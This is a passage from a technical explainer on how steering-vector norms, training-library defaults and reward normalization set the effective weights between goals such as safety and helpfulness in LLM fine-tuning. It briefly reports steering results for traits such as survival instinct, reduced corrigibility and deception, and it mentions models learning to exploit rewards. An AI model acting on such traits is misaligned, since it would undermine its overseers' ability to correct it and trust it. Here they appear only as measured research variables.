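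| Both vectors | 14.3 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both vectors, coefficients doubled | 22.7 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

Adding the second vector cuts the first one's share from 0.20 to 0.14, although the two don't overlap and the first one's coefficient hasn't changed. The second vector makes the total longer, so the layer divides by a larger number. Similarly, an extra reward increases the shared divisor when developers add rewards before normalizing. The ratio between the two vectors stays at 1 to 5.

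Doubling both coefficients brings the first vector's share back up only to 0.18, and the share can never exceed 0.20 however large the common coefficient becomes. Doubling also reduces the original activation's share to 0.44. That activation carries the model's information about the prompt and the text so far, so its shrinking share may explain why strong steering produces gibberish.

Restoring the activation's original length after the addition doesn't help either, because it shrinks every component by the same factor. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* compared CAA with a version that restores the length, and the two behaved very similarly at every strength. We would expect this if the next normalization layer removes most of the difference between them.

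### Ways to choose the length

Developers have several alternatives to using the vectors as extracted. In the table, m is the average norm of the vectors for a chosen set of behaviours.

| Rule | Push for trait k | What is equal between traits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw norm | αvₖ | Only the coefficient |
| Unit norm | αvₖ/‖vₖ‖ | Length of the push |
| Equalized over a set | αm · vₖ/‖vₖ‖ | Length of the push |
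| Scaled by activation norm | α‖h‖ · vₖ/‖vₖ‖ | Relative strength |
| Calibrated by behaviour | Rescale α so that −1 and 1 mark the ends of the useful range | Position within each trait's range |
| Rotation | Turn h towards vₖ without changing its length | Target angle |

Normalizing steering vectors to unit length, equalizing their norms across a set, and scaling them by activation norm all give the vectors at one layer equal lengths. These methods therefore produce the same balance between traits when the vectors are added, and differ only by a common factor. That factor determines how strong the whole intervention is relative to the model's own activation, and affects how easily a coefficient carries over to another layer or model.

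The definition of activation norm can also vary. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) averages the activations and gives every vector the norm of that average. Raj averages the norms of individual activations. Averaging the activations first cancels the parts that differ between tokens, so the first method never gives a larger number than the second on the same data. Two developers who both scale by activation norm could therefore use the same coefficient but steer with different strengths.

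A long steering vector may mean that the model represents the trait very distinctly, which equal norms would hide. But it may also mean that the two sets of examples differ in some other way. Xenos and colleagues tested this by building vectors for ten concepts from examples that mostly came from one topic. Without correction, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. A vector of length 1 with that similarity has a component of only 0.53 perpendicular to the topic's direction. Giving two vectors equal norms therefore doesn't ensure that they contain equal amounts of the intended traits.

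Rotation doesn't require choosing a length for the steering vector, because it turns the activation towards the trait within a two-dimensional plane. However, it only changes the part of the activation that lies in that plane. If an activation with a norm of 10 has a component of length 1 there, even a half turn moves the activation by only 2, which is a relative strength of 0.2. The same target angle can therefore have a large effect on one token and a small effect on another.

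### When one trait changes the steering of another

According to Ogasawara and colleagues, CAA equalizes norms across all the behaviours in a study. They object that including one trait, such as sycophancy, changes the steering of another, such as wealth-seeking. For example, if three vectors have norms of 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so a coefficient of 1 adds a push of length 4 for each trait. If the developer drops the third trait, the average falls to 3 and the pushes for the other two become a quarter weaker, although their vectors and coefficients haven't changed.

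This problem affects any weight defined by a comparison set. It changes the strength of the two remaining traits relative to the model's own activation, but not the balance between them. A published coefficient therefore means little without the list of behaviours. Reporting the relative strength alongside the coefficient would reveal the change.

Ogasawara and colleagues' alternative is to calibrate each vector separately by its measured effect. They vary the coefficient and record f(α), the average amount by which the model's score (its logit) for the answer that shows the trait exceeds its score for the other answer. They then choose the interval from A to B that contains zero and minimizes

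½(|f_min − f(A)| + |f_max − f(B)|) + γ(1 − (f(B) − f(A))/(B − A))

The first part favours an interval whose ends reach the lowest and highest scores, and the second favours a steep rise between them. The paper sets γ to 0.1 and relabels A as −1 and B as 1. For a power-seeking vector, the curve was flat below about −0.6 and fell again above 0.5. Without calibration, a coefficient of 1 would have been past the peak.

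Ogasawara and colleagues describe a linear map for the relabelling and give an interval from −0.8 to 1.3 as an example. A single straight line would map a coefficient of 0 to 0.25, so the model would still receive a quarter of the vector at the setting meant to be neutral. Using separate scales above and below zero avoids this.

Calibration makes a coefficient of 1 the end of each trait's useful range, but some ranges are much wider than others, so equal coefficients can have unequal effects. In tests of the full method, with wealth-seeking also steered to −1, moving the coefficient from −1 to 1 changed the corrigibility score by 6.9 and the myopia score by 1.3, about a fivefold difference.

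The full method also sets the activation's position along each vector instead of adding a fixed amount, so it accounts for how much of a trait is already present. Suppose two activations have positions of 1 and 5 along a vector of length 1, and the target is 6. The code adds 5 to the first and 1 to the second, so both reach the target, whereas adding 3 to each would leave them at 4 and 8.

Ogasawara and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on sets of questions about bias, toxicity and truthfulness. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the desired answer.

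| Method | Bias | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Addition, uncalibrated | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Addition, calibrated | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting the position | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Setting the position in separated coordinates | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Calibrating the length undid much of the damage from plain addition, but the model still did slightly worse on bias than with no steering, and clearly worse on the other two. Only setting the position improved on the unsteered model.

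The separated coordinates in the last row give each trait its own axis even when the vectors overlap, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which the code sets the traits. For pairs of highly correlated traits, one trait's coefficient affected the other trait's score about half as much with separated coordinates as with addition (a standard deviation of 0.83, compared with 1.51).

Adding α along one axis and converting back gives exactly h + αv when v has length 1, so the coordinates alone cannot improve on plain addition. But Ogasawara and colleagues report that addition in these coordinates raised warmth from 30.0 to 42.0 in the therapy example. If the code follows the formulas, that gain must come from another difference between the runs, such as the sizes of the pushes.

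### Unit norms in a writing task

Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 vectors for writing traits such as rhetorical questions, rhyme and a formal tone. For each trait, they first searched for the layer and coefficient that gave the strongest expression while keeping coherence at 75 or above. They then combined two traits in four ways:

- adding the tuned vectors after removing the second one's overlap with the first
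- applying the tuned vectors at different layers
- averaging the tuned vectors
- averaging vectors of length 1 and multiplying by a single coefficient

GPT-4.1-mini scored each trait and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100. The standard errors for the trait scores are about 4 to 6 points.

| Model | Method | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Overlap removed | 45.2 | 48.3 | 36.8 |
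| | Different layers | 51.3 | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| | Tuned mean | 43.2 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| | Unit norm, layer 16 | 39.4 | 33.5 | 97.0 |
| | Unit norm, layer 20 | 63.0 | 49.7 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Overlap removed | 63.9 | 49.0 | 56.0 |
| | Different layers | 55.2 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| | Tuned mean | 61.9 | 42.8 | 65.0 |
| | Unit norm, layer 16 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 94.5 |
| | Unit norm, layer 20 | 55.8 | 42.6 | 87.6 |

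Scaling the vectors to unit norm gave by far the most coherent text, but this may be because the steering was weaker. With two traits and a coefficient of twice the average norm, each trait contributes a vector of average length. The tuned coefficients could be as high as 5.5, or 2.75 after averaging. A fair test would compare raw and unit norms at the same total strength.

Subbiah and colleagues report that one trait often dominated the other, and that this seemed more common with unit norms. For Qwen, the averages are consistent with this: the gap between the traits is 13.3 points with unit norms at layer 20, and at most 4.4 with the tuned methods. For Llama, however, the tuned mean has the largest gap, at 19.1 points. The averages can also understate dominance, because pairs in which the first trait wins can cancel out pairs in which the second does. At the least, equal norms didn't reliably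 balance the traits.

Averaging also creates a hidden weight that depends on the number of traits. With a fixed coefficient, each of four traits gets half the push it would get in a pair. If the vectors are perpendicular, the total push also shrinks by a factor of √2. When Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four unit-norm vectors, coherence rose and trait expression fell as they added traits. They suggest raising the coefficient to compensate.

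### ORBIT's joint rotation

ORBIT rotates the activation once for all the traits. For each token, it measures how far the activation points away from each trait and uses these amounts as weights to compute a single target direction. It then turns the part of the activation that lies in the traits' shared subspace towards that target and leaves the rest unchanged.

The weights therefore depend on the activations instead of the vectors' norms, but they also depend on an arbitrary zero point. ORBIT treats a token as opposing a trait if its activation has a negative component along the trait's vector. Zero need not lie midway between examples with and without the trait. If it is badly placed, the trait could get too much weight on every token or no weight on any token.

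Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with CAA on five conversational tones and five personality traits, including empathy, deception and sycophancy. For each combination, they set CAA's coefficient to the largest value that kept the text coherent. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages for pairs, with coherence after the slash.

| Model | Set | Unsteered | CAA | ORBIT |
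|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tones | 5.06 / 90.8 | 5.72 / 86.2 | 5.94 / 88.0 |
| | Traits | 1.76 / 93.3 | 2.50 / 88.0 | 4.03 / 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tones | 5.07 / 90.9 | 6.00 / 85.8 | 6.44 / 86.8 |
| | Traits | 1.66 / 93.9 | 1.69 / 83.9 | 3.44 / 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tones | 4.98 / 90.4 | 5.67 / 85.7 | 6.09 / 88.8 |
| | Traits | 1.69 / 92.9 | 2.27 / 87.8 | 3.36 / 89.7 |

ORBIT scored higher in every row, especially on personality traits. An average can hide a trait that got worse, so Ghasemi and colleagues also measured the change in whichever trait improved least. For pairs of tones on the smallest model, this change was −0.08 with CAA and 0.29 with ORBIT. With three tones, it was −0.99 for both, so a joint rotation doesn't always prevent one trait from getting worse.

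The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vector length. ORBIT acts before every attention and feed-forward block, whereas CAA acts at one layer. The version of ORBIT in the table also adds a push after the rotation. On pairs of traits with Qwen, rotation alone reached an average of 2.43, and adding the push raised it to 3.51. ORBIT builds that push from the raw difference between examples with and without the trait, so a trait with a longer vector gets a larger push, which partly restores the hidden weight.

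Ghasemi and colleagues also tried simpler ways of combining rotations that don't use a shared subspace. On Llama-3.2-3B, averaging separate rotations for empathy and sycophancy raised empathy from 6.75 to 7.25 but sycophancy only from 1.94 to 2.00. ORBIT raised them to 8.75 and 3.44. Keeping the activation's length fixed was therefore not enough to move both traits. ORBIT's advantage was much smaller for the concise and expert tones, where its mean score was 7.03 and the simpler method's was 6.91.

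### Equal norms do not give equal effects

CAA's original results show the difference for one trait at a time. The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B assigned to the answer showing each trait. If Ogasawara and colleagues' description of CAA applies here, all seven vectors had the same norm.

| Trait | Coefficient −1 | Unsteered | Coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
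| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Changing the coefficient from −1 to 1 moved corrigibility by 0.38 and sycophancy by 0.04. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy slightly, but this could be noise, since there were only 50 test questions per trait. Panickssery and colleagues steered all seven traits at layer 13, which may suit some traits better than others.

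Giving each vector a different length could bring these effects closer together, but only up to a point. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) tested coefficients up to 10 in either direction, beyond which the model wrote gibberish. The largest change in the model's answers still varied widely between behaviours, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on both Llama 8B and Llama 70B. If a trait's largest possible change is small, the effect on a stronger trait can only be matched to it by reducing the stronger effect.

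Raj's control experiments show that a steering vector's effect depends strongly on its direction. At the coefficients he selected, CAA vectors changed the probability of the intended behaviour by an average of 0.08 to 0.17, depending on the model, while random vectors of the same length changed it by no more than 0.004 on average.

Relative strength did predict damage to the model's other abilities. Raj chose coefficients that kept scores on three standard benchmarks from falling by more than 3 percentage points, then tested abilities he hadn't used to choose them. The loss on ordinary text rose with η (rank correlation 0.82 across four models and seven behaviours), and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by an average of 10 points. Equal norms are therefore a reasonable way to limit the disruption each vector causes, but they don't give each trait an equal effect on behaviour.

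## Measuring and setting the weights in practice

Every training library applies a default normalization if the developer does not choose one. The comparison below covers Hugging Face's TRL, ByteDance's verl, the ModelScope community's SWIFT and PyTorch's TorchRL. The settings come from TRL's *GRPO Trainer*, verl's *Config Explanation* and source code, SWIFT's *Command line parameters*, and TorchRL's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo*.

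### What a user gets without choosing

| Library | Loss reduction | Reward scaling | Several rewards | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, development version after v1.6.0 (June 2026) | Token averaging | Group standard deviation | Sum-then-normalize | 0 |
| verl (2026), with GRPO selected | Token averaging | Group standard deviation | Standardizes one total per response | Penalty off; 0.001 if switched on in the loss |
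| SWIFT v4.4 (2026) | Response averaging | – | – | 0.04 |
| TorchRL 0.11 | Token averaging | Group standard deviation | Standardizes one total per response | Penalty off |

(A dash marks a default left out of the comparison.) In the earlier batch of ten short refusals and ten long solutions, SWIFT's default reduction gives the refusals half the weight, while averaging over all tokens in the batch gives them 2.4%. A developer who moves a script from SWIFT to TRL without setting these options therefore changes the weight on safety and also drops the KL penalty.

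Upgrading a library can have the same effect. TRL's default KL coefficient was 0.04 in early 2025 but had become 0 by v0.22.1, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Upgrading across that change removes the KL penalty from any script that relies on the default. verl changed its default coefficient for the entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, to 0 in v0.3. TorchRL still adds one with a coefficient of 0.01.

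The name of an algorithm doesn't determine the weights either. The *grpo series* documentation for AReaL, another training library, lists a GRPO preset that computes both the mean and the standard deviation over the whole batch instead of each group. The Dr. GRPO recipe in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* (August 2026) selects fixed-length division but doesn't turn off reward scaling. With the default in the table, a user who copies it still divides by the group's standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO was designed to avoid. By default, SWIFT's version of SimPO adds an ordinary language-modelling loss with a coefficient of 1.

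Some options don't do what a user would expect. If a user selects GSPO in verl and asks for token averaging, the code averages over responses anyway. TRL and SWIFT both offer a reduction called "bnpo". SWIFT's *Loss Types* describes it as averaging over all response tokens, but TRL's version counts only the tokens in the local batch, so with one response per device it averages over responses instead.

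The documentation can also be inconsistent. TRL's printed formula for its default reduction divides by the number of tokens in a group, but in the description of the setting, the divisor is the number of tokens in the whole accumulated batch. verl's page gives the default coefficient for a KL penalty inside the reward as 0.005 in the configuration and 0.001 in the explanation below it. Readers can resolve such discrepancies only by checking the code and the run's saved configuration.

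The code may apply weights that don't appear in its options. TorchRL averages the policy loss over response tokens only, but it averages the optional KL penalty over every position in the padded batch, counting prompts and padding as zeros. If response tokens fill a tenth of the positions, the effective KL coefficient is a tenth of the one the developer set. One very long response adds padding to all the others, which weakens the penalty for the whole batch.

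verl's optional GDPO code does something similar in its batch step, which standardizes the advantages over tokens instead of responses. Suppose half the responses are right, with advantages of 1 and 500 tokens each, and half are wrong, with advantages of −1 and 1,000 tokens each. The average over tokens is −0.33, so the final advantages are 1.41 and −0.71. A prompt on which all the responses tie should have advantages of zero, but in this batch it would get about 0.35 for every response.

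### Finding the effective weights

The loss value is a poor guide to the weights. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a TRL user's loss stayed near zero throughout training. A respondent multiplied the final KL of 0.00055 by the default β of 0.04 and got 0.000022, almost exactly the reported loss. The standardized advantages sum to zero, so the KL penalty accounted for nearly all of the loss value. Yet the gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, and the model was learning from its rewards.

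The following procedure measures the weights more directly.

1. Save each response's raw score on every reward, along with its prompt, length and final advantage.
2. Compute each reward's variance within each group, average over the groups and take the square root.
3. Count the share of groups in which each reward is active.
4. Compute each weighted reward's covariance share of the total within groups, both before and after the library's normalization.
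5. On a few saved batches, compute the gradient of each term separately, and compare the gradients' lengths and angles.
6. In short runs, double and halve one coefficient at a time, then measure every goal on prompts outside the training set.

TRL's standard logs include each reward's mean and standard deviation, and the fraction of samples from groups in which the total reward doesn't vary. They don't include covariances or the share of active groups for each reward, but a reward function can save extra columns alongside the responses, which is enough to compute both afterwards.

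Counting active groups also catches simple mistakes. Hugging Face's example of training on mathematics and code labels its coding prompts "code", but the coding reward checks for the label "coding". The reward therefore never scores a response, and its effective weight is 0 despite its nominal weight of 1.

The fifth step works because the advantage is a sum of one part per reward, as long as the divisors stay at their measured values. Before any clipping, the full gradient g is then the sum of one gradient gₖ per reward, plus those of the KL penalty and any other terms. Each needs its own backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient. The share

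gₖ · g / ‖g‖²

plays the same role as the covariance share, including as a warning when it is negative. For a run with Adam, dividing every parameter's gradient by √v before computing the shares gives a better estimate of the actual step.

A gradient from a small batch may be mostly noise, which inflates its length. One check is to split the prompts into two random halves and take the dot product of a term's gradients on the two halves. The noise in the two gradients is independent, so on average the dot product equals the squared length of the true gradient.

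### An invented log

The following invented log covers four prompts with four responses each. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a safety check gives 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Both objectives have a coefficient of 1.

| Prompt | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 8, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

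The helpfulness variances within the groups are 5, 1, 5 and 1, which average 3. The safety variances are 0.1875, 0, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.109. Taking square roots of these averages gives standard deviations of 1.73 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. Safety is active in half the groups. The covariances are −0.75, 0, −1 and 0, which average −0.4375. The average is negative because the unsafe responses are more helpful.

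The total has a variance of 3 + 0.109 − 2 × 0.4375 = 2.234. Safety's covariance share is (0.109 − 0.4375)/2.234, or −15%, so training would make the model less safe even though safety has a coefficient of 1. The response with the highest total is unsafe in both groups where safety varies.

To give both rewards the same standard deviation, the developer would multiply the safety reward by 1.73/0.33, or 5.24 before rounding. The table compares this coefficient with some alternatives.

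| Safety coefficient | Safety's share of the raw total | Safety's share after GRPO's division | Unsafe responses with a positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15% | −10% | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 1 of 3 |
| 5.24 | 50% | 43% | 1 of 3 |
| 6.5 | 92% | 64% | 0 of 3 |

The right coefficient depends on what the developer wants. A coefficient above 4 gives safety a positive share, and 5.24 equalizes the two spreads. The coefficient must exceed 6 to ensure that no unsafe response gets a positive advantage. Above 6.9, helpfulness's share of the raw total becomes negative. GRPO's division changes the shares because it enlarges the advantages on prompts 2 and 4, where only helpfulness varies.

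Using the standard deviations over the whole batch would give a coefficient of 5.84 instead of 5.24, because they include differences between prompts.

Suppose that at a coefficient of 5.24 the helpfulness gradient has a length of 2.0, the safety gradient has a length of 0.8, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3. The squared length of their sum is 4 + 0.64 − 0.96 = 3.68. Safety would then account for (0.64 − 0.48)/3.68, or 4%, of the update, despite accounting for 43% of the variance of the advantages. This could happen if the safe responses were short refusals and the code averaged over tokens. Short runs with coefficients of 5 and 10 would be a sensible next step.

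With only 16 responses, these estimates would be far too noisy to use in a real run. A developer would need hundreds of groups and would have to repeat the measurement as the policy changed. Even then, each measure would miss some things.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Spread within groups | Correlations between rewards, and whether the differences are real or noise |
| Share of active groups | Whether the model always earns an inactive reward or never does |
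| Covariance share | Response length, the loss reduction, and any term outside the advantage |
| Gradient lengths and angles | Where training ends up, and clipping on later updates from the same batch |
| Short runs | Slow effects, such as a model gradually learning to exploit a reward |

The short runs come closest to measuring what matters, because they record behaviour. They also use the most compute, and a run that ends early can miss a late recovery like the one in NVIDIA's GDPO experiments.

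### Is there a neutral scale?

Choosing 5.24 assumes that a typical difference in safety is worth a typical difference in helpfulness. Economists and philosophers have long known why it is hard to find a scale that avoids this assumption. In standard decision theory, a person's choices between gambles fix a utility function only up to scale and offset, so if u describes the choices, au + b does too for any positive a. Suppose option A leads option B by 4 points on one such utility and trails it by 3 on another. A has the higher sum, but doubling the second utility gives B the higher sum. Because the doubled utility describes the same preferences, information about each utility separately cannot settle the comparison.

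MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) study this problem in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, where the aim is to combine the preferences of different people, or the verdicts of different moral theories for someone unsure which is true. One method gives every utility function the same range from its worst option to its best, and another gives every function the same variance. They favour variance, arguing that it does better at giving each party an equal say. The range depends only on the best and worst options, so normalizing by it can let a single extreme option shrink the differences between all the others.

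Both methods depend on which options are compared. In an example with four possible responses to a risky request, A scores 6 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, B scores 2 and 7, C scores 0 and 0, and D scores 12 and 0. The table gives each response's total after dividing the scores by their range or by their standard deviation, with and without D.

| Rule | A, B without D | A, B, D with D |
|---|---|---|
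| Equal ranges | 1.57, 1.33 | 1.07, 1.17, 1.00 |
| Equal variances | 3.80, 3.24 | 2.67, 2.81, 2.62 |
| Nash product, with C as the fallback | 24, 14 | 24, 14, 0 |

Without D, A ranks first under both kinds of scaling. Adding D puts B first, although A and B haven't changed. D widens the spread of helpfulness, so each point of helpfulness counts for less.

Standardizing rewards within a group is a form of variance normalization over whatever responses the policy happened to sample. One extremely helpful but unsafe sample can therefore change the ranking of the others. Computing the standard deviations on a fixed set of responses removes this instability, but the developer still has to choose the set.

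The Nash product, from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, avoids the problem of scale. It multiplies the parties' gains over a fallback, which is what they get if they fail to agree:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Doubling one utility doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same. Adding D doesn't affect the comparison of A with B either, as long as the fallback stays fixed.

The rule still contains weights. The gradient of the product's logarithm is ∇u₁/(u₁ − d₁) + ∇u₂/(u₂ − d₂), so each goal's weight per point is one divided by its gain over the fallback. If helpfulness is 4 points above its fallback and safety is 1 point above, a point of safety counts four times as much as a point of helpfulness. The weights therefore depend on the fallback. In the example, moving the fallback for safety from 0 to 3 changes the products to 6 for A and 8 for B, so B wins. A developer might use the model's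 scores before training as the fallback, but then the model's existing strong performance on a goal doesn't count toward the product.

A developer can also raise each gain to a power to make one goal count more. With exponents of 2 and 1, a 1% increase in the first gain is worth about a 2% increase in the second, whatever units the gains are measured in. This makes exponents easier to carry over between reward models than ordinary coefficients, but someone still has to choose them.

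### Setting targets in place of weights

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how many points of helpfulness one harmful response is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Safe RLHF*. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score the cost of harm, then maximized the helpfulness score R subject to a limit on the average cost C. A learned multiplier λ enforces the limit, as in Constrained GRPO, and the policy trains on

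(R − λC)/(1 + λ)

Their cost model also learned to classify responses as harmful or harmless, which gives its scores a meaningful zero point.

Three rounds of training reduced harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Llama, from 53.1% to 2.5% on the evaluation prompts. Dai, Pan and colleagues also compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, ranging from 0.01 to 100. The most extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the learned multiplier.

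This comparison shows that a good weight is hard to guess, but a fixed weight might still work. If λ settles at some value, a run with that value as a fixed weight has the same stationary points. The learned multiplier's advantage must then come either from finding a value in the wide gaps between the sweep's seven values, which span a ten-thousandfold range, or from changing the weight during training. A fixed-weight run using the final λ would help separate these explanations.

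Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used targets for a different purpose in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 on dialogue with two rewards and found that, beyond a certain score on each, further increases coincided with worse conversations, as judged by a separate evaluation. These thresholds depended on both rewards together because the rewards were correlated. Their method learns a multiplier for each reward so that training doesn't push its score past the threshold. The method depends on the quality of the separate evaluation, which is needed to find the thresholds.

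Both studies predate the widespread use of GRPO, and Girgis and colleagues later showed that a learned multiplier doesn't remove the effects of normalization. verl includes another target-based method, the adaptive KL controller from OpenAI's 2019 experiments, but it is off by default.

Targets can have more natural units than weights. "At most 1% of responses break the rule" means the same thing however the code scales the penalty, although it depends on how the check defines a violation and which prompts the developer uses. By contrast, a limit on a cost model's average score has an arbitrary unit, and it lets many very safe responses offset a few extremely harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 40 average −0.5, which would satisfy a limit of zero.

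The value judgement then lies in the choice of limit. A limit of 1% needs as much justification as a weight of 5, because tightening it to 0.5% may reduce helpfulness and loosening it to 2% may cause harm. If the policy has reached the best trade-off it can, the final multiplier λ is the amount of reward lost for each unit by which the limit tightens. A developer who finds that amount unreasonably high or low has a reason to reconsider the limit. If the model cannot meet the limit, λ does not measure this trade-off, because it keeps rising until it reaches whatever cap the code sets.

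### What a paper should report

Coefficients alone are not enough for another team to reproduce a paper's weights. The team also needs the following:

- the library, its version or commit, and the full configuration of the run, including settings left at their defaults
- each reward's formula, range and offset, any clipping, and the exact reward model
- each coefficient, and whether the code applies it before or after standardizing
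- the group size, whether the mean and the divisor come from the group, the batch or a running average, and the small constant added to the divisor (10⁻⁶ in verl)
- the order of adding and standardizing, any batch step, and whether the code discards or redraws groups in which all responses tie
- the loss reduction, what it averages over, the treatment of truncated responses, and the number of responses per device
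- the KL coefficient, with the penalty's estimator, placement and reduction, and the reference model
- the coefficients and reductions of any entropy bonus or supervised loss
- the optimizer and the limit on the gradient norm
- the number of prompts for each goal, and the average response length on each
- each reward's spread within groups, share of active groups and covariance share at the start, middle and end of training
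- any targets, with the multipliers at the end of training
- for steering, the layer, the relative strength of each push, and the set of behaviours used to normalize the vectors
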